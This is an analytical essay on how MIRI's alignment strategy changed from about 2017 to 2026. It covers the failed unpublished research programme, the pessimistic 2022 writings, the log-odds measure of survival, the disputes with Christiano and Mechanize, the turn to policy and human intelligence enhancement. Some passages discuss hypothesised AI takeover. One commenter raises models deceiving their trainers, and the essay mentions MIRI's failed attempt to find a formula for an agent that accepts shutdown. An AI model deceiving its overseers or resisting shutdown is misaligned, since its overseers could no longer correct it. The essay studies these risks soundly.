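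The donors' point also applies to anyone who wants to draw lessons from the programme. An outsider can see when it began and ended, which tools the team used, roughly how many people MIRI employed and how much the whole organisation spent. MIRI planned a budget of 2.1 to 2.5 million dollars for 2017. In December 2020, it expected to have spent slightly above 7.4 million that year, more than planned, mostly because of moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic (MIRI, 2020). Those totals also cover administration and agent foundations, so the programme itself cost less, by an unknown amount. Former staff have said a little about the work. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, wrote that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's goals, looking for obstacles in the surrounding research that he could clear away.

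Although the programme's failure is public, nobody outside MIRI can see the evidence that would explain it or check whether the ideas were good. Another group that wanted to try a similar approach could not find out which parts MIRI had tried, where they failed, or whether a better team might have fixed them.

### The statement of December 2020

MIRI described slow but real progress until a year before it gave up the programme. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called the year's work "steady and significant", and blamed its pace partly on the usual difficulties of software development. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he and his colleagues would notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things rank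 against one another. He was disappointed not to have exciting results by then, but still predicted them "before too long". MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

The measure of progress in that account is a feeling of growing clarity. The feeling may have been accurate, since people often understand something better before they can use it. But a team can grow less confused every week for years and still be far from a result, so the feeling gives little idea of how much work remains.

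Twelve months later, the programme was no longer MIRI's main effort. Soares wrote in the December 2020 update that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their own work. He did not know whether it had failed because the team carried out the work badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the project. Others moved to different experiments or left.

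MIRI lost hope in the research partly because it was going slowly. It quotes Soares as saying that the field works under a deadline, so if a project is going slowly enough, "we're better off giving up and pivoting to new projects". This appears to be the first of MIRI's main public statements on strategy to give the deadline as a reason to drop research. Until then, MIRI had cited the shortage of time as a reason to start theory early and to hire engineers. It still believed time was short, but it now estimated that the work was progressing more slowly.

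The new projects were to be technical. Soares wanted work with a real chance of getting the first AGI systems built on foundations that people could align. MIRI considered housing several research approaches, committing to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, or carrying ideas from the old programme into another plan. It did not list policy as an option, and turned to policy only in 2023.

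So a deadline alone is only a reason to prefer faster research. In 2020 MIRI was already pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from other groups, but had not yet given up on finding a better one.

### What MIRI did not give up

MIRI continued to work on agent foundations after its 2020 update, though readers sometimes take the update as the moment when it abandoned them. The research directions that MIRI began in 2017 had run alongside this work from the start. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described an expanded agent foundations agenda as a continuing major focus, alongside new directions better suited to experiments in code. When someone wrote online that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI staff member replied that the update scaled back only the directions begun in 2017, and that work on agent foundations and embedded agency was continuing.

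The confusion came partly from the name "agent foundations". The person who had made the claim explained that he meant any research into the basic nature of agency, which included the 2017 programme. Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with the old. MIRI used the term more narrowly, for the problems in its 2014 agenda and in *Embedded Agency*.

MIRI named two pieces of public research from 2020 as the most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without assuming where the agent ends and its environment begins. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the true world may not be among the possibilities one can consider, the difficulty Emmy faces in *Embedded Agency*.

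This work was hardly closer to changing how anybody built an AI system, but the deadline didn't count against it. That was because the December statement was mostly about where Soares and Yudkowsky would put their own main effort, and MIRI's more mathematical researchers largely decided for themselves what to study. MIRI could let a few people continue with slow work that its leaders would not choose for themselves. In 2024 it stopped doing that too, and parted with the team.

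In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave his own opinion, not MIRI's, of both lines of work. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. He thought an ambitious push by many people on a speculative idea had been "absolutely the right bet", but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, which is late for the 2017 programme, so he may have misremembered the years or meant a follow-up project.

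The comparison favours the work that MIRI published, because ideas that stay inside one organisation can't become basic to anybody else's discussions, however good they are. His grade for agent foundations also reflects its influence on how people think about agents, and research can have a lot of that influence without making any AI system safer. He did not grade either programme on whether it could change how somebody builds superintelligence before the deadline, which is the standard in the argument against theory.

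### How much one failure can show

Of the three causes Soares suggested, only the inherent difficulty of the domain bears directly on how hard alignment is. If the cause was bad management or a flawed theory, another team or a different theory might succeed. Even the inherent difficulty might be specific to MIRI's particular task, which was to find a replacement for the central method of modern AI. Researchers who hope to align systems trained by gradient descent could accept that no such replacement is within reach and see no reason to change their plans.

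The failure of a long shot is also weak evidence that alignment is extremely hard. Suppose somebody thinks alignment is equally likely to be moderately or extremely hard, and gives such a programme a one in five chance of success in the moderate case and one in fifty in the extreme case. If the programme fails, their probability that alignment is extremely hard should rise from 50% to about 55%. If they had expected success four times in five in the moderate case, it should rise to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The employee's description of a speculative idea that "had a shot" fits the one-in-five estimate better. Soares sounded more confident in 2018, when he wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon, so he had reason to learn more from the failure than an outsider who had expected little.

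The team's slow progress may be more informative than its failure to finish, because it bears on how many years the work would need. But a twofold delay doesn't make a decades-long problem hopeless. In the model from the previous section, with a deadline ten years away, raising the median work needed from 20 years to 40 lowers the gain from doubling the field only from 26 points to 16. Progress would have to be about ten times slower than expected before the gain fell below one point. MIRI said its results came later than it had hoped, but never said by what factor.

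MIRI's earlier forecasts give some idea of how far such expectations can be trusted. For 2015 and 2016, Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five research areas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and MIRI later scored the outcomes. Of the ten predictions MIRI lists, five were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. The biggest miss was in Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself, where he predicted a 1 for 2016 and MIRI scored a 4. Soares was forecasting only one year ahead, in fields he knew well, and his own organisation graded the results. Estimates of when a whole theory will be finished therefore need much wider margins of error in both directions.

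Perhaps more telling, MIRI had doubled its research team in the two years to the end of 2019 and more than doubled its yearly spending since 2017, but its leaders still judged the main programme too slow. This fits Soares's view that the decisive steps had to be done one after another, and it counts somewhat against the hope that engineers' hours would produce progress. But new staff need training and the pandemic disrupted the final year, both of which could also have slowed the work.

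The failure of one unpublished programme, for reasons its own leader could not identify, is too little evidence to explain why MIRI's estimate of the time alignment needs grew from years to generations. In 2017 MIRI planned to explain why alignment might need "a major multi-year investment of research effort", and it thought such an investment might be nearly enough. By 2025 it was writing that alignment could easily take generations. Its AGI forecasts changed much less, since in 2017 its researchers gave AGI a fair chance of arriving after 2035, and the median answer in their 2023 poll pointed to about 2032. The gap between the time needed and the time available therefore grew mostly because MIRI came to think alignment was harder. Part of that change reflects a harder target, because Soares in 2018 hoped only to align systems that perform limited tasks, which is easier than aligning an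 unrestricted superintelligence.

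## 2021 and 2022: pessimism made public

A year after Soares wrote that MIRI's main programme had largely failed, Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about the rest of the field. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked how he would redirect alignment researchers if he could assign their work. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought almost everybody was choosing projects that were sure to produce a paper but would be useless against a superintelligence. He respected Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks and thought it was on a path to something important, but he expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late".

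By July 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares had published three longer texts that were similarly pessimistic. In the 2022 texts, they are as gloomy about politics as about alignment, and they call for more technical research. MIRI turned toward politics later, announcing in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably rank above research.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted a mock announcement on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Given the date, readers asked how much of it he meant. A MIRI staff member answered, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and the last answer were jokes and the rest was sincere. Not everyone at MIRI was equally pessimistic. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

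The pessimism was already several years old. The staff member recalled a 2014 newspaper report in which Soares gave humanity a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose into double digits for a while. Soares also co-wrote the agent foundations agenda in 2014, so he recommended theory even when he thought success very unlikely.

### A time limit and a single try

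In June 2022 Yudkowsky followed with "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points on why artificial general intelligence would be lethal. MIRI later published a revised edition on its website. In both versions he denies that alignment is impossible. He wrote that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He illustrated this with an example from the history of machine learning. For decades most neural networks passed their signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that carries the training signal badly through many layers. Its replacement, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expected the builders of the first superintelligence to be working with alignment's equivalent of sigmoids.

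He thought two constraints made the problem lethal. The first was a deadline, because he guessed that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The second was that the first serious failure would kill everybody, so nobody could learn from it. He thought ordinary science would find the answer if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He said either constraint alone would be a threat to humanity by historical standards.

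The sigmoid example only partly supports the case against theory. A delay of decades can mean that a problem needs decades of work, or that everybody has missed one simple idea, which somebody might find next year. If alignment is like that, forecasts of its difficulty should be very wide, and in the model from the section on 2013 to 2016, theory is worth funding if the forecast is wide enough, however pessimistic its median. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he thought the field would not recognise the idea when it came. He wrote that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. MIRI's own record was also discouraging, since it had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown.

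He was also pessimistic about restraint. He thought that if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this outcome, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI began to demand such a halt once politicians and the public started to take notice of AI in 2023.

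### A century at the present rate

Soares's estimate of the difficulty matters most here. In July 2022, his *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* went through about a dozen approaches to alignment and asked whether each addressed what he considered the central problem. His *A central AI alignment problem* had described that problem just before. At some point an AI system acquires abilities that work far outside the situations it trained on, as humans did when they went from hunting to landing on the Moon, but nothing ensures that its goals carry over equally well. Soares had illustrated this in 2018 with evolution and birth control.

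Soares offered a simplified version of the task, which was to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and keeps doing so after its abilities increase sharply. This should be easier than building one that tells the truth, because diamond is carbon atoms in a regular lattice, while truthfulness depends on what people understand and on what counts as manipulating them. Soares thought nobody had any idea how to build even the diamond-making AI. Most of the proposals he reviewed relied on assumptions that removed the difficulty, for instance that a system would gain all its abilities through training, where developers could correct its goals at every step.

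He exempted a few people, among them Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI had singled out in 2020, because they were studying things about minds that really were confusing. But he expected that, at the rate of the past decade, it would take a century of such research to understand minds well enough to align them.

This estimate is in years of work at the present rate, the unit required for the argument against theory. In the earlier model, a median of 100 years and a deadline 10 years away give theory a 1% chance of being ready in time. Soares also wondered what would happen if fifty people tried this sort of research instead of "3–6". If ten times as many people made progress ten times as fast, the chance would be 50%. If they only tripled the speed, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones, it would still be about 11%.

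An estimate in years at the present rate depends on both how much work a problem needs and how many people are doing it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares, MIRI's executive director, attributed his pessimism to almost nobody working on the problem, which he thought was normally hard. He called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because alignment was extraordinarily difficult technically, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". Anyone who accepts that diagnosis should want more people on the central problem, so his pessimism in 2022 was an argument for more theory.

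It was unclear whether anyone could find those people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical researchers in AI safety, but Soares thought nearly all of them were working on something else. The essay agrees that the field was off track, but it is optimistic and places its hopes in experiments. It argues that there were too few researchers, not that they were in the wrong field.

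Soares was more pessimistic about politics than about research. He thought the chance of an agreement among the leading AI companies had passed in about late 2015, and that global coordination "can't be done". He endorsed attempts to prove him wrong, and suggested that people practise on pandemic preparedness, since the world had just been warned about pandemics. He conceded that good enough coordination would be a way to win, but argued that officials could not tell real solutions from bad ones, that an unaligned AI became cheaper to build every year, and that people would still need a technical answer.

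### Advice for researchers who expect to fail

In the April 2022 announcement, Yudkowsky warned against a kind of reasoning that tempts people in desperate situations. A researcher whose scheme works only if some unlikely thing is true decides to assume it, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replied that even if this reasoning were sound, a person could use it only once, and in practice people use it again each time they meet bad news. Four independent assumptions that are each 30% likely have less than a 1% chance of all being true, so a plan that depends on them is very unlikely to help.

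Theorists can make this mistake too. Anyone who plans a fifty-year research programme because a halt might provide the time is making one such assumption. That is legitimate if they discount the value of the work for the chance that no halt happens. It becomes the error Yudkowsky described if they forget the discount, or if they also assume that the halt will bring funding, recruits and governments willing to wait.

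He advised people to work on the world as they thought it was and to prepare for a "miracle", MIRI's term for a surprise that showed its model to be wrong in a hopeful direction. Nobody could predict the surprise, so the preparation had to be general. Yudkowsky wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine learning experiments without publishing them. The MIRI staff member also suggested working out which surprises were plausible, what early evidence of each would look like, and how to act on it quickly.

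In comments later in 2022, the same staff member said MIRI wanted to see research that was unlikely to succeed but would be very helpful in the world MIRI expected if it did. He thought the field had too much work that was more likely to succeed but would help only if alignment turned out to be easy. He hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever had gone best.

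Soares had a similar hope. He doubted John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts, but he valued it because its success would solve a large part of the problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such agendas, largely uncorrelated, he would start to think the odds were favourable. If each agenda has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 5% with five independent agendas and about 63% with a hundred. But if the agendas share a mistaken premise, they will fail together, and the extra ninety-five will add little.

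MIRI was not going to run the hundred agendas. The staff member said it had no plan of its own for solving alignment. It would help fund any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope", and would put the whole organisation behind one with significant hope, but it knew of none. Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped focusing on research and were explaining their views in public, partly because they had come to think franker discussion would improve humanity's chances. The staff member still thought trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, whether or not it was the best use of the two men's time.

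### Counting survival in bits

Someone who expects to fail still needs a way to compare projects. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", which hardly motivates anyone. He proposed to count progress in the log odds of survival instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and every doubling of the odds counts as one bit. If a project raises the chance from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it earns

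$$\log_2\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log_2\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

bits. Going from 1% to 2% earns about one bit. So does going from 50% to 67%, although that adds 17 percentage points and the other adds one.

The table applies both measures to the earlier model, with a certain deadline of 10 years and no halt.

| Median work needed | Chance at present rate | Chance at doubled rate | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
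|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 95% | 99% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 24% | 50% | 26 | 1.6 |
| 200 years | 0.14% | 1.07% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 years | 0.000006% | 0.0002% | 0.0002 | 5.1 |

The two measures lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Doubling the field is worth the most in percentage points when the median estimate of the time needed is about 14 years, and it is worth the least in bits at exactly the same median. Above that median, doubling the field is worth more bits as theory's prospects get worse. A forecaster who expects to need 2,000 years would assign it three times as many bits as one who expects to need 20, even though it would raise the first forecaster's estimated chance of success by only about one in 500,000.

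Plain probability should guide the choice, because people want humanity to survive, and a bit of log odds matters only as far as it raises the chance of survival. The choice of measure often makes no difference, since if all the options start from the same chance, the one that raises it most also adds the most bits. At a median of 200 years, a 30-year halt would raise the chance of success from 0.14% to 5.4%, a gain of 5.4 bits, against 3.0 for doubling the field. Measuring in log odds therefore doesn't strengthen the case for theory over a halt that somebody could actually bring about.

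The two measures rank projects differently when a person is unsure how hard the problem is and averages bits over the possibilities. Suppose the median is equally likely to be 20 years or 200. One project would double the field's rate only if the median is 20, and another only if it is 200. On average, the project for the harder case adds 1.5 bits and the other adds 0.8. But the project for the easier case adds about 13 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the other adds half a point. Anyone using log odds therefore has to work out the overall chance first and then convert it to log odds.

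Yudkowsky himself seems to have decided how hard to work by the probability of survival, not its log odds. He wrote that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, which is where an extra bit of log odds raises the probability most, and that he was now trying a little less hard. The log odds were meant to keep people honest and working once survival looked less likely than that. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity", but in 80 seconds* describes the proposal as changing the goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival, and warns that changing goals is risky. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the log odds for the sake of argument but found the talk of dying depressing and doubted that it would help him raise them. His title comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win.

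Measuring progress in bits has some merit when several efforts build on one another. At a median of 200 years, three successive doublings of the field's rate add 0.9, then 4.3, then 12.6 percentage points. The first looks nearly worthless alone, but the others would achieve much less without it. In bits, the gains are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.9, which gives proper credit to whoever goes first. That credit is deserved only if others are likely to follow, and using plain probability leads to the same answer once the estimate includes their efforts.

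### Does anyone know how hard alignment is?

In June 2022, Paul Christiano challenged MIRI's estimate of alignment's difficulty in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He agreed that powerful AI might well take control from humanity permanently, and that people would have to get alignment right on the first try that mattered. But he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. He also expected AI to speed up research, including alignment research, well before any system could easily overpower everyone.

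Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's confidence, which seemed to rest largely on Yudkowsky's own experience of working on alignment, when society as a whole had put very little effort into the problem. Christiano concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that it might still be very hard. That uncertainty undermines the case against theory, but it doesn't specifically support agent foundations. If researchers can learn as much from experiments as Christiano expected, experiments may be a better use of their effort.

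MIRI's texts contain an answer to the point about experiments. In his list, Yudkowsky granted that researchers could deliberately produce some of a superintelligence's problems early, in weaker systems. But they would have to foresee the problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still held in a far more capable system. He doubted they could do all three for every problem that could kill everyone. He also expected a sudden gain in ability to break many safeguards at once. Soares, imagining a conversation with more hopeful colleagues, allowed that alignment might be easy but said people still had to try to solve it. He did not expect much more warning evidence to arrive.

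That answer supports the claim that experiments are insufficient more strongly than it supports any particular number of years. Soares extrapolated his figure of a century from what a handful of people had produced over a decade, in a field with no agreed way to measure its progress. He admitted that one breakthrough might lead quickly to others.

The dispute reopened in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the answer, complained that the book's theory made no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They rejected the comparison between AI training and evolution because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent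 adjusts every connection in a network directly. They thought training was more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will predictably consider it immoral too.

Barnett and colleagues also denied that there would be only one try at alignment. They expected AI systems to pass through a period when, like Microsoft today, they would be too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and developers could notice problems and correct them. They argued that OpenAI's models had become far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed faults and patched them.

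Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, because a model has to be able to think of a strategy for deceiving its trainers before it can use one. Another commenter doubted that the argument depended on alien motives, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives could be disastrous.

GPT-5's obedience does little to settle this. Soares wrote in 2022 that he didn't expect language models to find ethical questions unusually difficult, so better behaviour in weak systems fits his view as well as his critics' and can't confirm his estimate. Critics can fairly complain that MIRI's view yields few early predictions, even if the view is true. Evidence from systems of intermediate ability could distinguish the two positions better. The difficulty estimate should fall if corrections made to weaker systems keep working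 as abilities grow, and rise if they repeatedly fail. In 2026 the two sides still haven't agreed on such a test, and MIRI's case for a halt still rests on an estimate that Christiano, and Barnett and colleagues, reject for different reasons.

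## 2023 to January 2024: MIRI puts policy ahead of research

In 2023 MIRI began to work for the kind of global agreement that Soares had thought impossible a year earlier. Malo Bourgon, who had recently succeeded him as chief executive, explained the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first priority was now policy, which meant making it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communications, mostly to support the policy work. Research came third, and it now included studies that would help with policy as well as technical work on alignment.

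MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood the relevant science far better, had good reason to trust that understanding, and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. Somebody would therefore have to do the research needed to end the halt. MIRI continued to fund technical alignment work, but was more doubtful that it would have enough time to succeed unless policy provided more.

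### Two changes of mind

MIRI said it moved policy ahead of research because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that the public and governments would respond to warnings.

The first change came partly from OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. They now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. That is a reason to expect less time to solve alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment needs more work.

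In autumn 2023, MIRI polled its staff on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most of the researchers who answered expected AGI in under ten years, but one answered 52. Without that answer, the mean would be about 10.4 years if ten people took part, or 12.6 if twenty did. A theory that takes fifty years to develop would be ready just in time on that researcher's forecast but too late on most colleagues' forecasts, which gave that researcher an extra reason to value theory.

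Most of the evidence for the second change was the attention that AI risk received. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, backed by an international agreement with real enforcement. His article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that it also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a United States Senate forum on AI risk. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the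 guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

All this showed that influential people would listen to the argument, but it gave very little evidence about whether governments would enforce a halt. The extinction statement didn't ask for one, and the companies whose heads signed it went on building more capable systems. MIRI saw only "a glimmer of hope". It thought early policy work might matter most later, for instance if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed politicians who already had a plan available.

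MIRI chose policy because every other plan it knew looked even less likely to work. Pessimism about theory alone would probably not have led it to make this choice. MIRI wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in alignment than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to one were so obvious. Its setbacks since 2020 had only led it to call for better research, but the political response in 2023 was new.

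An invented example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose that in 2022 a year of MIRI's work on research would have raised the chance of survival by ten in a million, and a year on policy by one in a million. If the research figure then halves, research is still five times better. If the policy figure also rises tenfold, policy becomes twice as good as research. A steep enough fall in the research figure alone could also reverse the ranking, but MIRI's hopes for research had been falling for three years without doing so.

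Pessimism about alignment still mattered. In the LessWrong discussion of the update, a MIRI staff member wrote that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time. Another participant, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, was less pessimistic. He thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident that it was hard. He estimated about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment failed, and about a 50% chance of losing it even if alignment succeeded, which he thought was more than enough to justify a pause. Somebody with his estimates can support both a halt and funding for theory, since extra research may well change the outcome when the odds are about even.

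MIRI's public case for a halt doesn't depend on its own estimate of how hard alignment is either. The staff member pointed out that policymakers can fairly easily learn that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. It is much harder for them to judge whether a solution is generations away. Relying on the claims that are easier to check is also safer for MIRI. One reader feared that if MIRI talked mainly about how hard alignment was, a few years of apparent progress, real or not, would ruin its credibility on everything else.

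Another reader complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that MIRI should do what it thinks will work, whatever the effect on morale. That is a fair defence of MIRI's choice, but the complaint also applies to its forecast, because a respected organisation that announces a field is too slow can make it slower by deterring recruits.

### Leaving alignment to smarter people

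A footnote to the update describes a more radical view held by Soares and Yudkowsky. They believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. It should first raise human intelligence, either biologically or through brain emulation (running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the more intelligent people who result.

Neither of them wants to give up superintelligence for good. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. But Soares expected regulators to struggle to tell when AI development had become safe to resume. He thought they would find it easier to judge whether enhancement had succeeded, and that enhancement was far less risky.

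Yudkowsky and Soares later gave their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment is solvable, but that people today can't reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. Alchemists, similarly, often believed they were close to making gold, and nothing in their training showed them they were wrong. Chemistry could recover from such errors, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt with superintelligence.

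They hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Their main example of what such ability can do is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before anyone could compare clocks on the ground with clocks in orbit. But he also spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded. The plan depends on people whose confidence is reliable, which great intelligence doesn't guarantee.

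The final step of this plan is still theoretical work. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders on the same website, expresses the hope that smarter people could develop "a theory of intelligence that works for AI alignment". Under this plan, a halt would do more than give present-day theorists extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies.

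Their view could also undermine the earlier conclusion, from the model with a deadline, that a long halt makes theory more valuable to a pessimist because it gives a slow field time to finish. That conclusion assumes present researchers would finish eventually. If they can't, or could never recognise the right answer, then no halt is long enough and adding more researchers like them achieves little.

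But it is unclear whether Soares and Yudkowsky mean that people today could never solve alignment or only that they would take too long. Their website is consistent with both. In 2022, Soares estimated that solving alignment would take a century at the field's pace at the time, which implies that ordinary people would eventually solve it.

### How long enhancement would take

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to enhancement, surveyed the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His goal is to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He thinks that handling AGI well requires solving philosophical problems that are beyond the present population in the few decades available. (He labels the numbers in his own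 comparison of the methods as made up.)

He thinks most of the methods that would work on adults are either weak or far off. Editing genes in an adult brain could add two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes act during childhood. Electrodes that link distant parts of a brain might help, but he guesses they would need over a million connections, and present implants have fewer than ten thousand. Brain emulation, the example in MIRI's footnote, worries him most, because even a partial success could be a major step towards AGI, and the copied mind might have different values from the original.

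He favours germline engineering, which here means giving a child a genome with many variants linked to high intelligence. Geneticists can already combine such variants into a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in measured IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or a little over a third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. The main technical obstacle is that, for a healthy child to develop, the edited cell also needs the right pattern of the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Nobody fully understands how to produce that pattern.

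A gain of 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of his target. If such children otherwise varied about as much as people do today, perhaps one in ten or twenty thousand would reach seven. So the method would need either much better genetic data or a very large number of children. The relation between genes and IQ would also have to hold far outside the observed range. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a 2026 post about funding for enhancement projects, Benson-Tilsen gives preventing disease as another reason to develop the technology. That might increase the number of children born this way, since parents could want it for their children's health.

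These children would also have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen answered this objection in August 2026 in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* ("reprogenetics" is his word for germline engineering). He accepts that the method has a built-in delay of at least 15 or 20 years, and agrees that it is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15. Under the median forecast in MIRI's poll, even children born in 2023 would still be at primary school when AGI arrived. Adult methods would avoid this delay, but he expects them to take decades too unless somebody funds a very large project. Each experiment could take months or years, and researchers don't yet know what would work.

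He thinks enhancement is worth pursuing anyway because nobody knows when AGI will come. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, the chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is about 5%. If enhancement would end the danger, having it ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore lower the total risk by about five percentage points. The benefit is about one point if the yearly chance is 10%, and about two and a half points if the yearly chance is constant and fits the median answer of MIRI's staff, nine years.

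This calculation applies equally to alignment theory. Finishing a theory in year 40 instead of year 50 would be worth exactly as much, so an enthusiast for enhancement can't dismiss theory just because it would take decades. Benson-Tilsen has a further reason to prefer enhancement, because he thinks alignment is too hard for people of present ability and that a given effort would bring enhancement forward by more. He also notes that if humanity has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a pause by a year.

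The earlier model gives a rough idea of what enhancement could do during a halt. If success takes a median of 200 years of work at the present rate, and a 30-year halt extends a 10-year deadline to 40 years, the chance of success without enhancement is 5.4%. If the biology takes 5 years and the children take 20 to grow up, the field does 25 years of work before they join. If it then works ten times as fast, it does another 150 years' worth in the remaining 15, and the chance of success rises to about 45%.

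Ordinary researchers still matter in this version. If the field works twice as fast until the enhanced researchers arrive, the chance rises from 45% to 50%. The same doubling added 12.6 points with a halt and no enhancement. If ordinary researchers' work turns out to be useless to the enhanced researchers, the chance is about 39%. The result depends almost entirely on the length of the halt and on the tenfold speed, which is a guess. If the biology takes 15 years instead of 5, the chance is about 20%, and if the halt lasts only 10 years, enhancement adds nothing.

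### Objections to enhancement

Many critics think there is no time for enhancement. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's overview, someone who had made the opposite career change, from enhancement to alignment, doubted that humanity had anywhere near enough time for a single generation. Benson-Tilsen guessed that there was time for between zero and three generations. A commenter on his post *New cause area* (2026) put the wait at 20 to 25 years and thought it more practical to work on alignment directly. The long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would allow enough time, but enhancement would then depend on the same unlikely political success as the rest of their plan.

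A halt might also have to control more than large data centres. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists ways his own project could increase the danger, without endorsing all of them. Money or curiosity might draw enhanced people to AI research, as they draw many gifted people now. Enhanced people might make the fastest progress on exploratory ideas, which need only ordinary computers and would be hard for regulators to detect. Brilliant people might help regulation less, because it depends on patient explanation and busy politicians' attention. AI would then advance faster while the rules stayed much the same.

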